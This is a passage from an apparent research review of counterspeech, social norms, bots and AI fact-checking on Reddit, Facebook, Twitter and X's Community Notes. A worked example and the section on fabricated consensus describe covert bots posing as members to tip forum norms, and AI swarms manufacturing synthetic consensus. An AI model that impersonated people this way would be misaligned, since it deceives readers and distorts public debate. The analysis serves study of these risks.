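The best randomised evidence from a live community is about posted rules. *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms* (Matias, 2019) reports an experiment run with the moderators of r/science, a Reddit community that then had 13.5 million subscribers. For 29 days in August and September 2016, the experiment placed a message at the top of a random subset of 2,190 discussions. The message, reproduced in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, said that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, medical advice and anything off topic, and that "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion."

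The outcome was whether moderators removed a newcomer's comment, so the moderators altered the site's code to hide from themselves which discussions carried the message. Without the message, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of following the rules. The message raised that chance by about 8 percentage points. It also increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70% on average, perhaps because people who had been afraid of harassment felt safer joining in.

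The increase in comments makes the better compliance harder to interpret. Judging by these averages, if a discussion without the message received 100 newcomer comments, moderators would remove about 48 of them. A similar discussion with the message would receive 170, and moderators would remove about 66. As Matias acknowledges, the total number of removed comments may therefore have gone up.

A change in who commented could also account for the whole improvement. Suppose the people who wrote the original 100 comments behaved as they would have anyway, and 73% of the 70 extra comments followed the rules. Overall compliance would then rise by the same 8 points without anyone changing their behaviour. The software could observe only people who commented, so Matias can't say how much of the improvement came from this change.

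The experiment also doesn't show why people complied. In a report on the early results, Matias describes posted rules as injunctive norms that rely on the threat of deletion, and some newcomers may have cared only about the threat. Nobody asked them what they thought other members approved of. Because they were new, they also had few expectations about the community for the message to change, whereas Anna has been reading her forum for a year.

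### Reminders about norms

*Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) compared seven short messages in an experiment with 4,081 Americans. Participants read one of the messages, or none, and then scrolled through 14 posts in an imitation of Facebook. Three messages concerned norms: what others do, what others approve of, and what the participant personally thought was right. The other four were prompts to calm down, think carefully, consider other people's point of view or protect one's reputation. The researchers measured engagement as each participant's total number of reactions, comments and shares.

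None of the messages significantly reduced engagement with harmful posts. For the most harmful posts, the estimated rate was 1.15 actions per ten posts without a message and 1.14 with the message about what others do. But the norm messages increased engagement with harmless posts. For the most harmless, the estimated rate rose from 1.65 to 2.77 with the message about what others do, and to 2.42 with the one about what others approve of.

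These messages didn't tell anyone what the norm was. The descriptive version asked participants to take into account "what you believe others would do", and someone who believes that most people enjoy mocking refugees could take that as encouragement. So the experiment tested the effect of reminding people of norms they already perceived, not of changing those norms. Counting all engagement together also treats an angry objection to a hateful post the same as an approving comment. And since each participant viewed invented posts alone, there was no community whose norms could shift.

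In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) set up six private communities on Reddit. They recruited 520 Americans through advertisements on the site and randomly assigned about 87 to each community. For four weeks in the summer of 2024, the members discussed 20 political issues. The researchers reminded members of two communities to stay civil and avoid harassment, paid members of two others to comment, and did not intervene in the last two.

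The reminders had no detectable effect on how toxic the comments were. But there was little room for improvement, because average toxicity was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 and most members were liberals who agreed with one another. The researchers also didn't enforce the reminders. Each condition had only two forums, so a single quarrelsome member could have changed the tone of half the forums in a condition.

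The weekly surveys suggest that members can badly misjudge their own community. The toxicity members perceived in a forum had a correlation of only 0.15 with the toxicity measured by software. People who never posted tended to see the discussions as more toxic than people who posted did. But among those who posted, people who saw more toxicity wrote more. If the same is true on the Station Road forum, the regulars Anna sees most often are the ones who mind hostility least and a poor guide to what the silent members think.

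### Volunteers on Facebook

Organised volunteers have tried counterspeech on a much larger scale than any researcher has. Sonntag (2019), in *Social Norms and Xenophobia*, studied #ichbinhier ("I am here"), a German group with about 35,000 members. About twice a day, its organisers chose a news article on Facebook that was attracting hateful comments. Members then replied under it and liked one another's comments. On average, 84 members took part each time, and they often wrote more than a fifth of all the comments.

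The organisers gave Sonntag the links from their private chat, which included articles they had considered but passed over. The group took on only one article at a time, so some of those it passed over were very similar to the ones it chose. Sonntag compared 178 chosen articles with 370 passed-over ones, matching them on their number of comments and likes and on how hateful the comments were. The treated group was about 20,000 people who had commented on a chosen article, or liked a comment there, before the volunteers arrived. The control group was about 61,500 people who had done the same on a passed-over article.

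In a typical week before the volunteers arrived, 25% of the treated group wrote or liked a hateful comment. Over the next two weeks, that figure fell by 5.3 percentage points relative to the control group. Most of the change came in the first week (7.6 points), and after the second week people largely returned to their earlier behavior. The drop was largest among people who had written or liked hateful comments less than once a week. They also commented less on politics and refugees, and slightly more on sport and the weather.

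These results are perhaps the best evidence from a live site that counterspeech restrains people who merely see it, but the effect on them is small and only just significant. About half of the treated group received a direct reply from a volunteer, and their chance of writing or liking hate fell by about 8.7 points. Among people who received no reply, it fell by 1.6 points. The volunteers chose whom to answer, so the two groups probably differed in other ways too.

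If people had inferred the norm from the number of objectors, interventions should have had more effect when volunteers wrote more of the comments. Sonntag found no such pattern and concludes that the replies probably worked as a kind of social punishment. The punishment seems to weaken quickly with repetition. A second intervention had roughly half the effect of the first, and there was no clear effect after three, although the people still commenting by then may have been those who cared least about criticism. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone planning a bot that criticizes the same people every day.

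On the articles themselves, the improvement came from a change in who took part. Total activity rose by up to 50%, partly because people outside the group joined in. The hateful share of the comments that non-members wrote or liked was about 3 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 21%. Sonntag checked the newcomers' earlier comments and found that these were already more moderate. The newcomers may have joined because the objections made the discussion feel safer, or because the extra activity led Facebook to show the article to more people.

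The organisers didn't choose articles at random, and they may have noticed differences that Sonntag's matching missed. The classifier also caught only 57% of hateful comments. Sonntag had no survey of what readers thought others approved of, so the only evidence for or against a change in norms is behaviour.

### Volunteers on Twitter

A larger shift occurred on German Twitter in 2018, but its cause is much harder to identify. The far-right group Reconquista Germanica had been running coordinated attacks there. In late April, the television satirist Jan Böhmermann encouraged viewers to form an opposing group, Reconquista Internet. Lasser and colleagues used the language of these two groups to measure extreme speech. *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online* (Garland, Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) examined 181,370 conversations from 2015 to 2018 under tweets by 23 news organisations,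 journalists and politicians.

Before May 2018, about 30% of the tweets in these conversations were hateful and 13% were counterspeech. By autumn, hate had fallen to around 25% and counterspeech had risen to 21 or 22%.

Part of that fall comes from the added counterspeech increasing the total number of tweets. If 30 of 100 tweets are hateful and 13 are counterspeech, volunteers have to add about 11 tweets to bring counterspeech up to 21.5% of the total. The 30 hateful tweets are then 27% of 111, so more than half of the five-point drop could have happened without anyone posting less hate. The volunteers' own tweets also count as counterspeech, so the rise in counterspeech doesn't show that anyone outside the group began to object.

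Outside events also make it hard to isolate the volunteers' effect. After their early success in the spring, almost every kind of tweet was followed by more hate for several months. Garland and colleagues link this backlash to the large far-right rallies of that summer, such as those in Chemnitz, and think that counter-rallies in October, including one in Berlin, helped counterspeech recover in the autumn. They make no causal claim about the volunteers. They also couldn't tell whether accounts had disappeared because their owners left or because Twitter suspended them, so they can't rule out that the results partly reflect a change in who was posting hate.

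Reconquista Internet peaked at 62,000 registered users in May, but it soon had only 4,000 to 5,000 active members, and by the end of July it had split into smaller groups. The new proportions of hate and counterspeech still held fairly steady until December. This is an encouraging hint that a shift can outlast the main effort behind it, though the smaller groups may have kept it going.

Garland and colleagues also found that while only the far-right group was organised, more counterspeech on one day predicted more hate and less counterspeech afterwards. Once the volunteers had organised, it predicted less hate and more counterspeech. They suggest that people object more readily when they expect others to support them, which is how Bicchieri's conditional followers would behave.

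### How a minority can tip a group

If people object only when they expect support, a small push might have a large effect. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, the software paired members at random, showed both partners the same photograph of a face and asked them to name it. They earned ten cents if they typed the same name and lost ten cents if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name.

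The researchers then had a few planted players in each group start typing a different name and stick to it. In the five groups where planted players made up less than 25% of the total, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new one at the end. In the other five groups, where the planted share was between 25% and 31%, most ordinary players switched. Two of the groups differed by only one planted player, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra player.

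A simple model reproduces this. Each ordinary player remembers the names used in the last 12 or so encounters and types the most common one. If 15% of the group insists on the new name, an ordinary player will see it in most of those 12 encounters about 1 time in 1,500. If 25% insist on it, that happens about 1 time in 70. Each player who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so a few early switches can set off many more.

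Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% figure is not universal. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, a 2026 paper on how conventions change, notes that the tipping point depends on how people meet in groups, and cites experiments in which researchers predicted it from measurable features of the population. The tipping point also depends on which convention people prefer. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, a minority of less than 10% was enough when players liked the new name twice as much as the old one. This situation resembles a forum where most members privately dislike the attacks but keep quiet.

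The game leaves out a lot of what makes hate speech hard to change. The players had no reason to care what a stranger in a photograph was called, and they were paid to agree. On a forum, some members enjoy the attacks, and those who object risk abuse. The planted players also stayed until the end of the game, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the new name would have survived without them.

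### A worked example with bots

These numbers are invented. Suppose the Station Road forum has 100 members, who all see every objection to an attack on the hostel families. Ten always object. Another 30 will object if they see 20 objectors, and 40 more will object if they see 35. The remaining 20 never object.

Without outside help, the forum stays at ten objectors, although 80 members would object if enough others did. Suppose an operator adds ten bots that everyone takes for members. Members then see 20 objectors, so the group of 30 joins in. That makes 40 people and ten bots, which is enough for the group of 40 to join. The forum now has 80 human objectors. When the operator switches the bots off, all 80 people continue, because they still see far more objectors than any of them needs.

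| What happens | Objectors members count at the start | Human objectors at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 10 | 10 |
| Ten bots that pass for members | 20 | 80 |
| Ten bots that members count at half weight | 15 | 10 |
| Ten bots that pass for members, but five of the original objectors stop | 15 | 5 |

If the bots are labelled and members count each as half a person, the total is 15 and nobody joins. Doubling the number of bots probably wouldn't help, since more replies from the same operator add little evidence of disapproval. Adding bots also fails if five of the original objectors leave the job to them, as some bystanders in the study by Wang and colleagues were happy to do. The forum then has 15 visible objectors, only five of them human. If the five who stopped don't return when the bots leave, the forum has half as many objectors as it started with.

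The example is also sensitive to small changes. Nine hidden bots would achieve nothing, and neither would ten if the group of 30 needed to see 21 objectors. A real operator doesn't know these thresholds. Some people may also stop objecting once enough others do it, as Cypris's participants perhaps did, in which case the 80 would not last. Still, the example shows why a trial in one forum could find a huge effect and a trial in a very similar forum could find none.

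### Anyone can fabricate a consensus

The same mechanism works for hateful posts. If 30 members would attack the hostel families once they saw 20 others doing so, ten bots could tip the forum toward attacks instead. Centola and colleagues anticipated such uses in 2018, citing research on people the Chinese government paid to steer online discussions without revealing who they were.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models make this much easier. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across several sites. Such accounts could post the same opinion in many communities and like one another's posts, creating what the paper calls a synthetic consensus.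 Readers who took each account for an independent person would greatly overestimate how many people agree.

Much of this is a forecast, and earlier campaigns had less effect than people feared. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think the campaign's reliance on human labour imposed limits that a swarm would not face.

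Apart from its aims, a covert counterspeech campaign like the ten hidden bots in the example closely fits the category of "coordinated synthetic personas", which *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) separates from swarms. In this category, several accounts keep different identities and spread the same message while people remain largely in charge. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for suspicious coordination instead of judging what accounts say. Such a detector would catch accounts covertly defending the hostel families as well as those attacking them.

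They also doubt that well-meaning swarms could cancel out malicious ones. Outrage tends to spread further than civility, and people with scruples can't use the deception and impersonation that make the malicious accounts effective.

Discovery of the bots could also undo a success. Suppose the 80 objectors in the example, all real people by then, learn about the bots and start to suspect that other members are fake, so that each counts an objection as only 0.4 of a person. The 80 objections now count as 32, which is below 35, so the group of 40 stops objecting. The remaining 40 count as 16, so the group of 30 stops too, and the forum is back to its original ten objectors.

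### The experiment nobody has run

No one appears to have randomly assigned whole communities to automated counterspeech and then measured what their members expect of one another. An experiment within one forum, where the bot answers some offenders but not others, can't measure a change in the forum's norm because everyone reads the same threads. If the bot changed what members thought was acceptable, the offenders it hadn't answered would improve too, and the comparison would show no effect.

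Paluck's radio experiment avoided this problem by assigning whole Rwandan communities to one programme or the other. To test counterspeech the same way, researchers could recruit 50 existing forums and randomly choose 25. A bot that identifies itself as a bot would answer hateful posts in those 25 for three months and then stop. Before it started, when it stopped and three months later, researchers would ask members of all 50 forums whether they disapproved of hateful posts and how many other members they thought did. They would also track everyone who belonged at the start, record who left, and compare people the bot had answered with people it hadn't. Adding a group of forums with human counterspeakers would show whether a bot's objections have less influence than a person's.

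This design needs far more people than an ordinary experiment, because members of the same forum resemble one another. They read the same threads and have the same moderators, so the 200th member adds less new information than the first. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. It is the share of all the variation in an outcome that comes from differences between communities. With *m* users in each community and an intraclass correlation of ρ, researchers calculate the design effect:

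design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

If each forum has 200 users and only 2% of the variation is between forums (an intraclass correlation of 0.02), the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98. An experiment with 10,000 users would then be only as informative as one with about 2,000 unrelated people (10,000 / 4.98).

With the equivalent of 1,000 independent participants in each half, the experiment could reliably detect an effect of about 0.13 standard deviations. The empathy message in Donnay's experiment reduced xenophobic tweets by 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small would take about 80 forums, or fewer if each forum's behaviour were measured beforehand. Recruiting more people within the same forums would hardly help. With 2,000 users in each of the 50 forums, the 100,000 participants would be equivalent to only about 2,400 independent ones. Doubling the number of forums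 to 100, with 200 users in each, would give the equivalent of about 4,000.

A large platform could easily run this experiment, but Condom-Tibau and colleagues note that platforms usually keep their own experiments secret and work with outside researchers only rarely and selectively. Researchers could create new communities, as Oswald and colleagues did, but a week-old forum has no settled norms to overturn. Simulating the members would be easier still, and groups of language models do form conventions and switch them at a tipping point, as human groups do. However, *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* cites warnings that such models are inconsistent and biased when they stand in for people.

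The most practical route is probably to work directly with volunteer moderators, as Matias did. Matias built software called CivilServant so that communities could run their own experiments. Fifty teams of moderators might well agree to test a bot, particularly if it saved them work. But moderators who volunteer probably run forums where most members already dislike hate, and the norms of those forums should be the easiest to shift.

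## Do machine-written corrections strengthen shared standards of evidence?

Most of the norms in these experiments concerned abuse, but the member who blamed the hostel families for the Station Road break-ins also made an unsupported claim about crime. On a forum with a strong epistemic norm, other members would expect him to give a source, and to withdraw the claim if the police figures contradicted it.

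A bot that posts the figures can stop people from sharing the false burglary story without strengthening this norm. The norm grows stronger only if members start asking for evidence when they see new claims, even when no bot replies, and expect one another to do the same.

How much members do for themselves depends on how the corrections reach them. A bot can correct false posts without being asked. Members can ask a chatbot, as people on X do when they write "@grok is this true?" under a post and Grok, the site's own AI model, answers in the thread. Software can also draft a correction that appears only if enough people approve it. This now happens in X's Community Notes, a programme in which volunteers attach short notes, usually with sources, to misleading posts.

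### Corrections nobody asked for

In the best-known test of unsolicited public corrections, *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) studied 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. They thought a public correction might make people pay more attention to accuracy, but might also make them defensive or more focused on how they looked to others. MIT News reports that the users had mixed politics, and that after being corrected they retweeted lower-quality, more partisan news. Their retweets also contained more toxic language.

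The researchers measured this over only 24 hours, so the change may have been a passing mood. It also appeared only in retweets, which take one click, and not in people's own tweets. Still, it gives reason to doubt that public corrections will teach offenders to be careful. In the dialogues about conspiracy theories, facts from a machine did lower belief, but those conversations were private.

A bot that replies unasked also picks the claim, finds the evidence and gives the answer itself. Anna may learn from its reply that break-ins fell after the hostel opened. But she hasn't seen any member ask for figures or look them up, so she has no reason to change her view of what members do about doubtful claims.

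### How Community Notes selects a note

Volunteers in X's Community Notes propose notes and rate one another's proposals as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 and 0. The software then selects notes that people who usually disagree with each other both find helpful. If it simply averaged the ratings, the larger political camp could decide which notes appeared.

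It does this by trying to predict every rating. As the online explainer *Community Notes by X* sets out, the predicted rating that user *u* gives note *n* is the sum of four terms:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + (*f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ)

- μ is a general mean, the same for every rating.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater's term, which is high for people who find most notes helpful.
- *i*ₙ is the note's own term, which is high if raters like the note more than the other terms would predict.
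- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the note's slant suits the rater and negative when it doesn't.

Nobody labels users as left or right. The software sets all these numbers together so that its predictions come close to the actual ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that people with negative factors tend to rate notes as left-leaning people do, and people with positive factors as right-leaning people do. X then shows a note if the note's own term is high enough, with a threshold of 0.4 according to the news site Indicator.

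Suppose volunteers propose two notes for the burglary post. Note A gives the police figures with a link. Note B gives the same figures and calls the author a racist. In this invented example, μ is 0.4, every rater's own term is 0, and each rater's viewpoint factor is −1 (left) or +1 (right).

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Note's own term | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Note's viewpoint factor | 0 | −0.5 |
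| Predicted rating from a left-leaning rater | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Predicted rating from a right-leaning rater | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Average if nine of ten raters lean left | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Does X show it? | Yes | No |

For a left-leaning rater, Note B's prediction is 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1. For a right-leaning rater, the last term becomes −0.5 and the prediction falls to 0. Note B has the higher average because most of the raters lean left, but only Note A passes the threshold.

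The real system has further rules, including a penalty that pulls each note's own term towards zero unless enough ratings justify a higher value. A good note that few people rate will therefore stay hidden.

The formula scores notes on approval across viewpoints, not on accuracy. A true note won't appear if one side rejects it, and an error could appear if both sides find it plausible. However, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study from before AI writers joined the programme, which found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate.

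Machine-written notes that need human approval are better suited to shaping norms than a bot that replies on its own. When a note appears, readers know that people with different politics found the correction helpful.

### What a note does to a post and its author

Once a note appears, people share the post much less. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. The second study also found that notes raised the odds of the author deleting the post by 103%. If 5% of authors would delete a post without a note, just under 10% would delete it with one.

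But *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites findings that notes have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened. Suppose a post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, 800 of them before the note appears. If the note cuts the remaining 200 by 46%, to 108, total reposts fall by only about 9%.

*Needs More Ratings* cites a finding that X shows no note on 91% of the posts for which somebody has proposed one. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, ISD, a research organisation, found visible notes on only 10% of the popular false claims it sampled, after an average delay of 46 hours. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one research team first found a 61% drop in the spread of posts with notes, and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Missing and late notes may help explain this apparent contradiction.

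People whose posts receive notes don't seem to become more careful. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026), which Mosleh also worked on, is the closest later test of the 2021 result. The researchers followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after X displayed a note on one of their posts. They compared these with similar posts for which volunteers had proposed a note that X never displayed. After a first note, the number of posts people wrote changed by −0.1% relative to the comparison group (margin of error −2.7% to +2.6%). The number of misleading posts, which the researchers identified with a GPT model, didn't change significantly either.

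The accounts whose earlier posts had been most misleading may even have reacted badly to a first note. This quarter of accounts wrote 10.2% more posts afterwards, and there was weaker evidence that they also wrote 8.3% more misleading ones. The difference between these accounts and the rest remained significant after a correction for the 14 characteristics the researchers examined. Defiance or publicity could explain these results. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), a review, reports that notes can draw attention to misleading posts and bring their authors likes and followers.

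The study by Chuai and colleagues differs from the 2021 experiment because it left out reposts, where the earlier effect appeared, and because a note approved by many people may feel different from a stranger's reply. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) cites evidence that correction by an individual can drive people back into like-minded circles, and that community notes seem to avoid this. On the available evidence, a personal correction may make people share worse sources for a day, while a community note does little to improve or worsen the habits of the person whose post it corrects.

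### Do people prefer machine-written notes?

In September 2025, X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes. Outside developers can build AI writers, whose notes go through the same ratings as everyone else's. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. By June, one program, the Community Writer, was producing 52%, according to Miller and colleagues, who built it and work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI.

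The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* compared 31,464 AI-written notes with about 392,000 human-written ones from September 2025 to March 2026.

| | AI-written notes | Human-written notes |
|---|---|---|
| X showed the note | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Raters found it helpful, among notes with a final verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Note included at least one link | 100% | 87.8% |
| Average number of links | 2.2 | 1.4 |
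| Median length in characters | 363 | 245 |

Part of the gap in the first row comes from X's rules. AI writers can propose notes only on posts they classify as misleading. Of the human notes, 17.6% classified the post as not misleading, and X doesn't display such notes. Leaving them out raises the human figure from 8.9% to about 10.8%. AI writers also work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about any post.

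Li and Bakker made a fairer comparison by looking at notes on the same posts. They compared 1,614 notes that their own AI writer published from November 2025 to January 2026 with 1,332 human notes. X showed 18.0% of the human notes and 13.1% of the AI's. But the AI could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the human notes usually came first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

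Raters knew which notes an AI had written, so the label evidently didn't stop them from approving those notes. They also tended to say that the AI's notes used more neutral language and better sources. But the AI's advantage varied more with raters' politics than the paper's summary suggests. In one of the paper's models, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 10 points higher than human notes on a 100-point scale, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher.

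All these comparisons measure approval, not accuracy. This matters more for machines than for people, because developers can train a machine to win approval. Miller and colleagues trained one of the Community Writer's models on what people had previously found helpful, and the program withdraws notes when early ratings suggest they will fail. Such training should produce well-supported notes if raters check the sources, but it could produce notes that only look well supported if raters judge them by their tone and the presence of a link.

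X's entry test for AI writers checks that at least 95% of their notes have working links, which doesn't establish that the linked pages support the notes. The Community Writer does more, such as comparing screenshots of the post with screenshots of the sources when the post has pictures or video. But none of these studies appears to have recorded how often human raters open the links.

### Asking Grok

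Many people ask chatbots to fact-check posts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected fact-checking requests made on X to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity. The latest version of their paper reports 1,555,275 requests in English between February and September 2025. Such requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

Few people make a habit of it, however. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges of all kinds from Grok's first three months on the site. About 77% of users had asked it only one thing. Grok's typical reply had 44 views and no likes, so a public request for evidence usually reaches few people. Some requests are also insincere, because people tag Grok to mock the person who wrote the post.

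Grok's accuracy is hard to judge because professional fact-checkers often disagree with one another. Renault and colleagues had three of them rate 188 posts. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that Grok-3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. By this measure the model was almost as good as a professional, but a reader who relied on either would often get an answer that another professional would dispute.

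That model is now old, and some recent results are better. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. But errors can persist even when a correction is easy to find. The British fact-checker Full Fact retested chatbots after publishing articles on the subjects it had asked about, and two Gemini models still gave false information about AI-generated images of Earth.

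A checker also needs to recognise questions it can't answer correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models give a wrong answer to such factual questions instead of declining. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort was 59%. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A chatbot that searches the web should meet fewer questions it can't answer, but people often want posts checked while the news is still breaking and there is little to find.

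Wrong verdicts matter because readers may adopt them. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed people political headlines with fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT. The model identified most of the false headlines, but its checks didn't consistently help people tell true headlines from false ones. The checks sometimes made people trust true headlines less or believe dubious ones more.

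Readers can catch a wrong verdict if it comes with evidence, but providing evidence is what Grok does worst. In Wack and Warren's sample of 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no support. The Community Writer also runs on Grok models, yet every AI-written note in R Street Institute's data had a link. The difference is probably due more to the rules than to the technology, since Community Notes expects sources and a reply in a thread can give a verdict without any.

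Grok has one advantage over Community Notes in that it can confirm true claims. Of the posts it called either true or false, it called 51.4% true, so about half of people's doubts were about posts that Grok considered accurate. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes supporting posts in the sample, but X's rules kept all of them hidden. A good standard of evidence should lead people to accept well-supported claims as well as reject false ones, and a system that displays only corrections can't help with the first part.

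Republicans and Democrats may also be choosing different AI fact-checkers. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok were more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. When people knew a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions also split by party, which didn't happen with Perplexity. Both camps could ask for evidence more often but agree less about whose answer settles an argument.

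### Do people stop checking for themselves?

Early signs suggest that Grok drew people away from Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok's launch to estimate how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below that estimate. However, three months of earlier data is a short basis for projecting a trend, and participation could have fallen for other reasons. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more requests to Grok were neither more nor less likely to receive a helpful note, but comparing posts can't rule out a site-wide decline.

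The arrival of AI note writers didn't cause an obvious drop in human-written notes at first. R Street Institute found that people still wrote about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026, and concluded that AI notes were adding to human notes rather than replacing them. Miller and colleagues agree. In June 2026, 42% of posts with a visible note had no human-proposed note, which they interpret as a sign that contributors saw the AI's note, found it helpful and didn't write their own. It may also mean that nobody else would have written a note on those posts.

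Their figures nevertheless suggest that readers now see slightly fewer human-written notes. The number of notes shown per day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer joined, and September 2026. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of them, as it had in June, people wrote at most 48%. For every 100 notes shown before, 186 were shown a year later, at most 89 of them written by people.

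AI writers could discourage human contributors over time. Indicator's analysis found that people whose first note just passed the threshold were 5% more likely to write another than people whose first note just missed it. If AI writers get to the easy posts first, fewer newcomers will have their first note pass. The effect is small, so any decline in contributions would probably be slow.

People still have to rate the notes, because AI writers can't. Volunteers practise the norm of checking evidence when they open the police figures and compare them with the note. If they approve a note because it sounds fair, they leave the research to a machine, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake.

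Since February 2026, X has also offered volunteers a more demanding role in collaborative notes, where Grok writes a draft, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then revise it. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected a fact or added context, and rarely adopted opinions about whether the post needed a note. Raters found the revised notes more helpful, especially when someone had challenged the draft's main claim.

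Collaborative notes on X, which people and AI write together, are probably the best example of an arrangement that gives people a reason to argue from evidence. But experienced contributors did most of the work, and X showed these notes less often than notes that people or AI had written alone, largely because too few people took part. Even across the whole programme, *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) counts only 930,000 people who have ever written or rated a note, while everyone else on X sees only the finished notes.

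### Less spread or a stronger norm?

Suppose Anna sees a note under the burglary story and decides not to share the story. She may have learned to look for evidence before sharing a claim, or she may have learned to look for a note. Reposts of the story fall by the same amount either way. The difference shows when she sees a false post without a note. She checks the post if she has learned to look for evidence, but if she has learned to rely on notes, she may take the lack of one as a sign that the post is true.

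People seem to find unmarked items more credible when others carry a warning. That would be a serious problem on X. Only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's final sample displayed a note, although someone had doubted each one enough to ask Grok about it.

The reactions of an author's audience would also be a sign of a norm, but the evidence on them is mixed. The 2025 review reports that readers post angrier and more disgusted replies to misleading posts once a note appears. These readers may be punishing the author for breaking an epistemic norm, or they may have already disliked the author and welcome a reason to criticize them. Followers seem more forgiving, since *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* found that people largely keep following authors who receive notes. Changing whom people follow is difficult in any case. Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025) showed 28,582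 advertisements for reliable health sources to followers of accounts that spread health misinformation, and only about 1% led to a click (*Follow Nudges without Budges*).

No study appears to have measured whether machine-written corrections make people cite more sources or expect others to do so. Wack and Warren didn't observe whether people accepted Grok's answers, and the studies of notes mostly track the post, its author or the raters.

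A test on forums like Station Road could compare three bots: one that posts a verdict on each doubtful claim, one that links to relevant evidence without a verdict, and one that only asks the author for a source. After three months, researchers would switch the bots off and count how often members supported their own claims and asked others to support theirs. They would also ask members whether they expected this of one another. The bot that gives verdicts would probably correct the most false claims while it was running. The bot that asks "Where did you read that?" would probably correct fewer, but any member could ask the same question after it was switched off.

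## Do machine-written corrections make people's speech and views more alike?

If the same few models answer doubtful claims on thousands of forums, members of those forums will read much the same sentences, sources and arguments. Even if every correction is accurate, people's wording, opinions or reasoning could become less varied (homogenisation).

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, treats language, perspective and reasoning as separate domains, and one can change without the others. Suppose a bot answers every claim about the hostel families with police figures. After a year, the Station Road regulars might all use its phrases, all come to support the hostel, or all argue from official statistics and no longer mention what they have seen for themselves.

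Agreement on a well-supported fact isn't a loss in itself. If 100 members who used to disagree about the break-ins all accept the police figures, they can still disagree about whether the town should take in more families. The community loses something valuable only if the corrections also make those other opinions more alike, or if the figures are wrong and nobody is left to say so.

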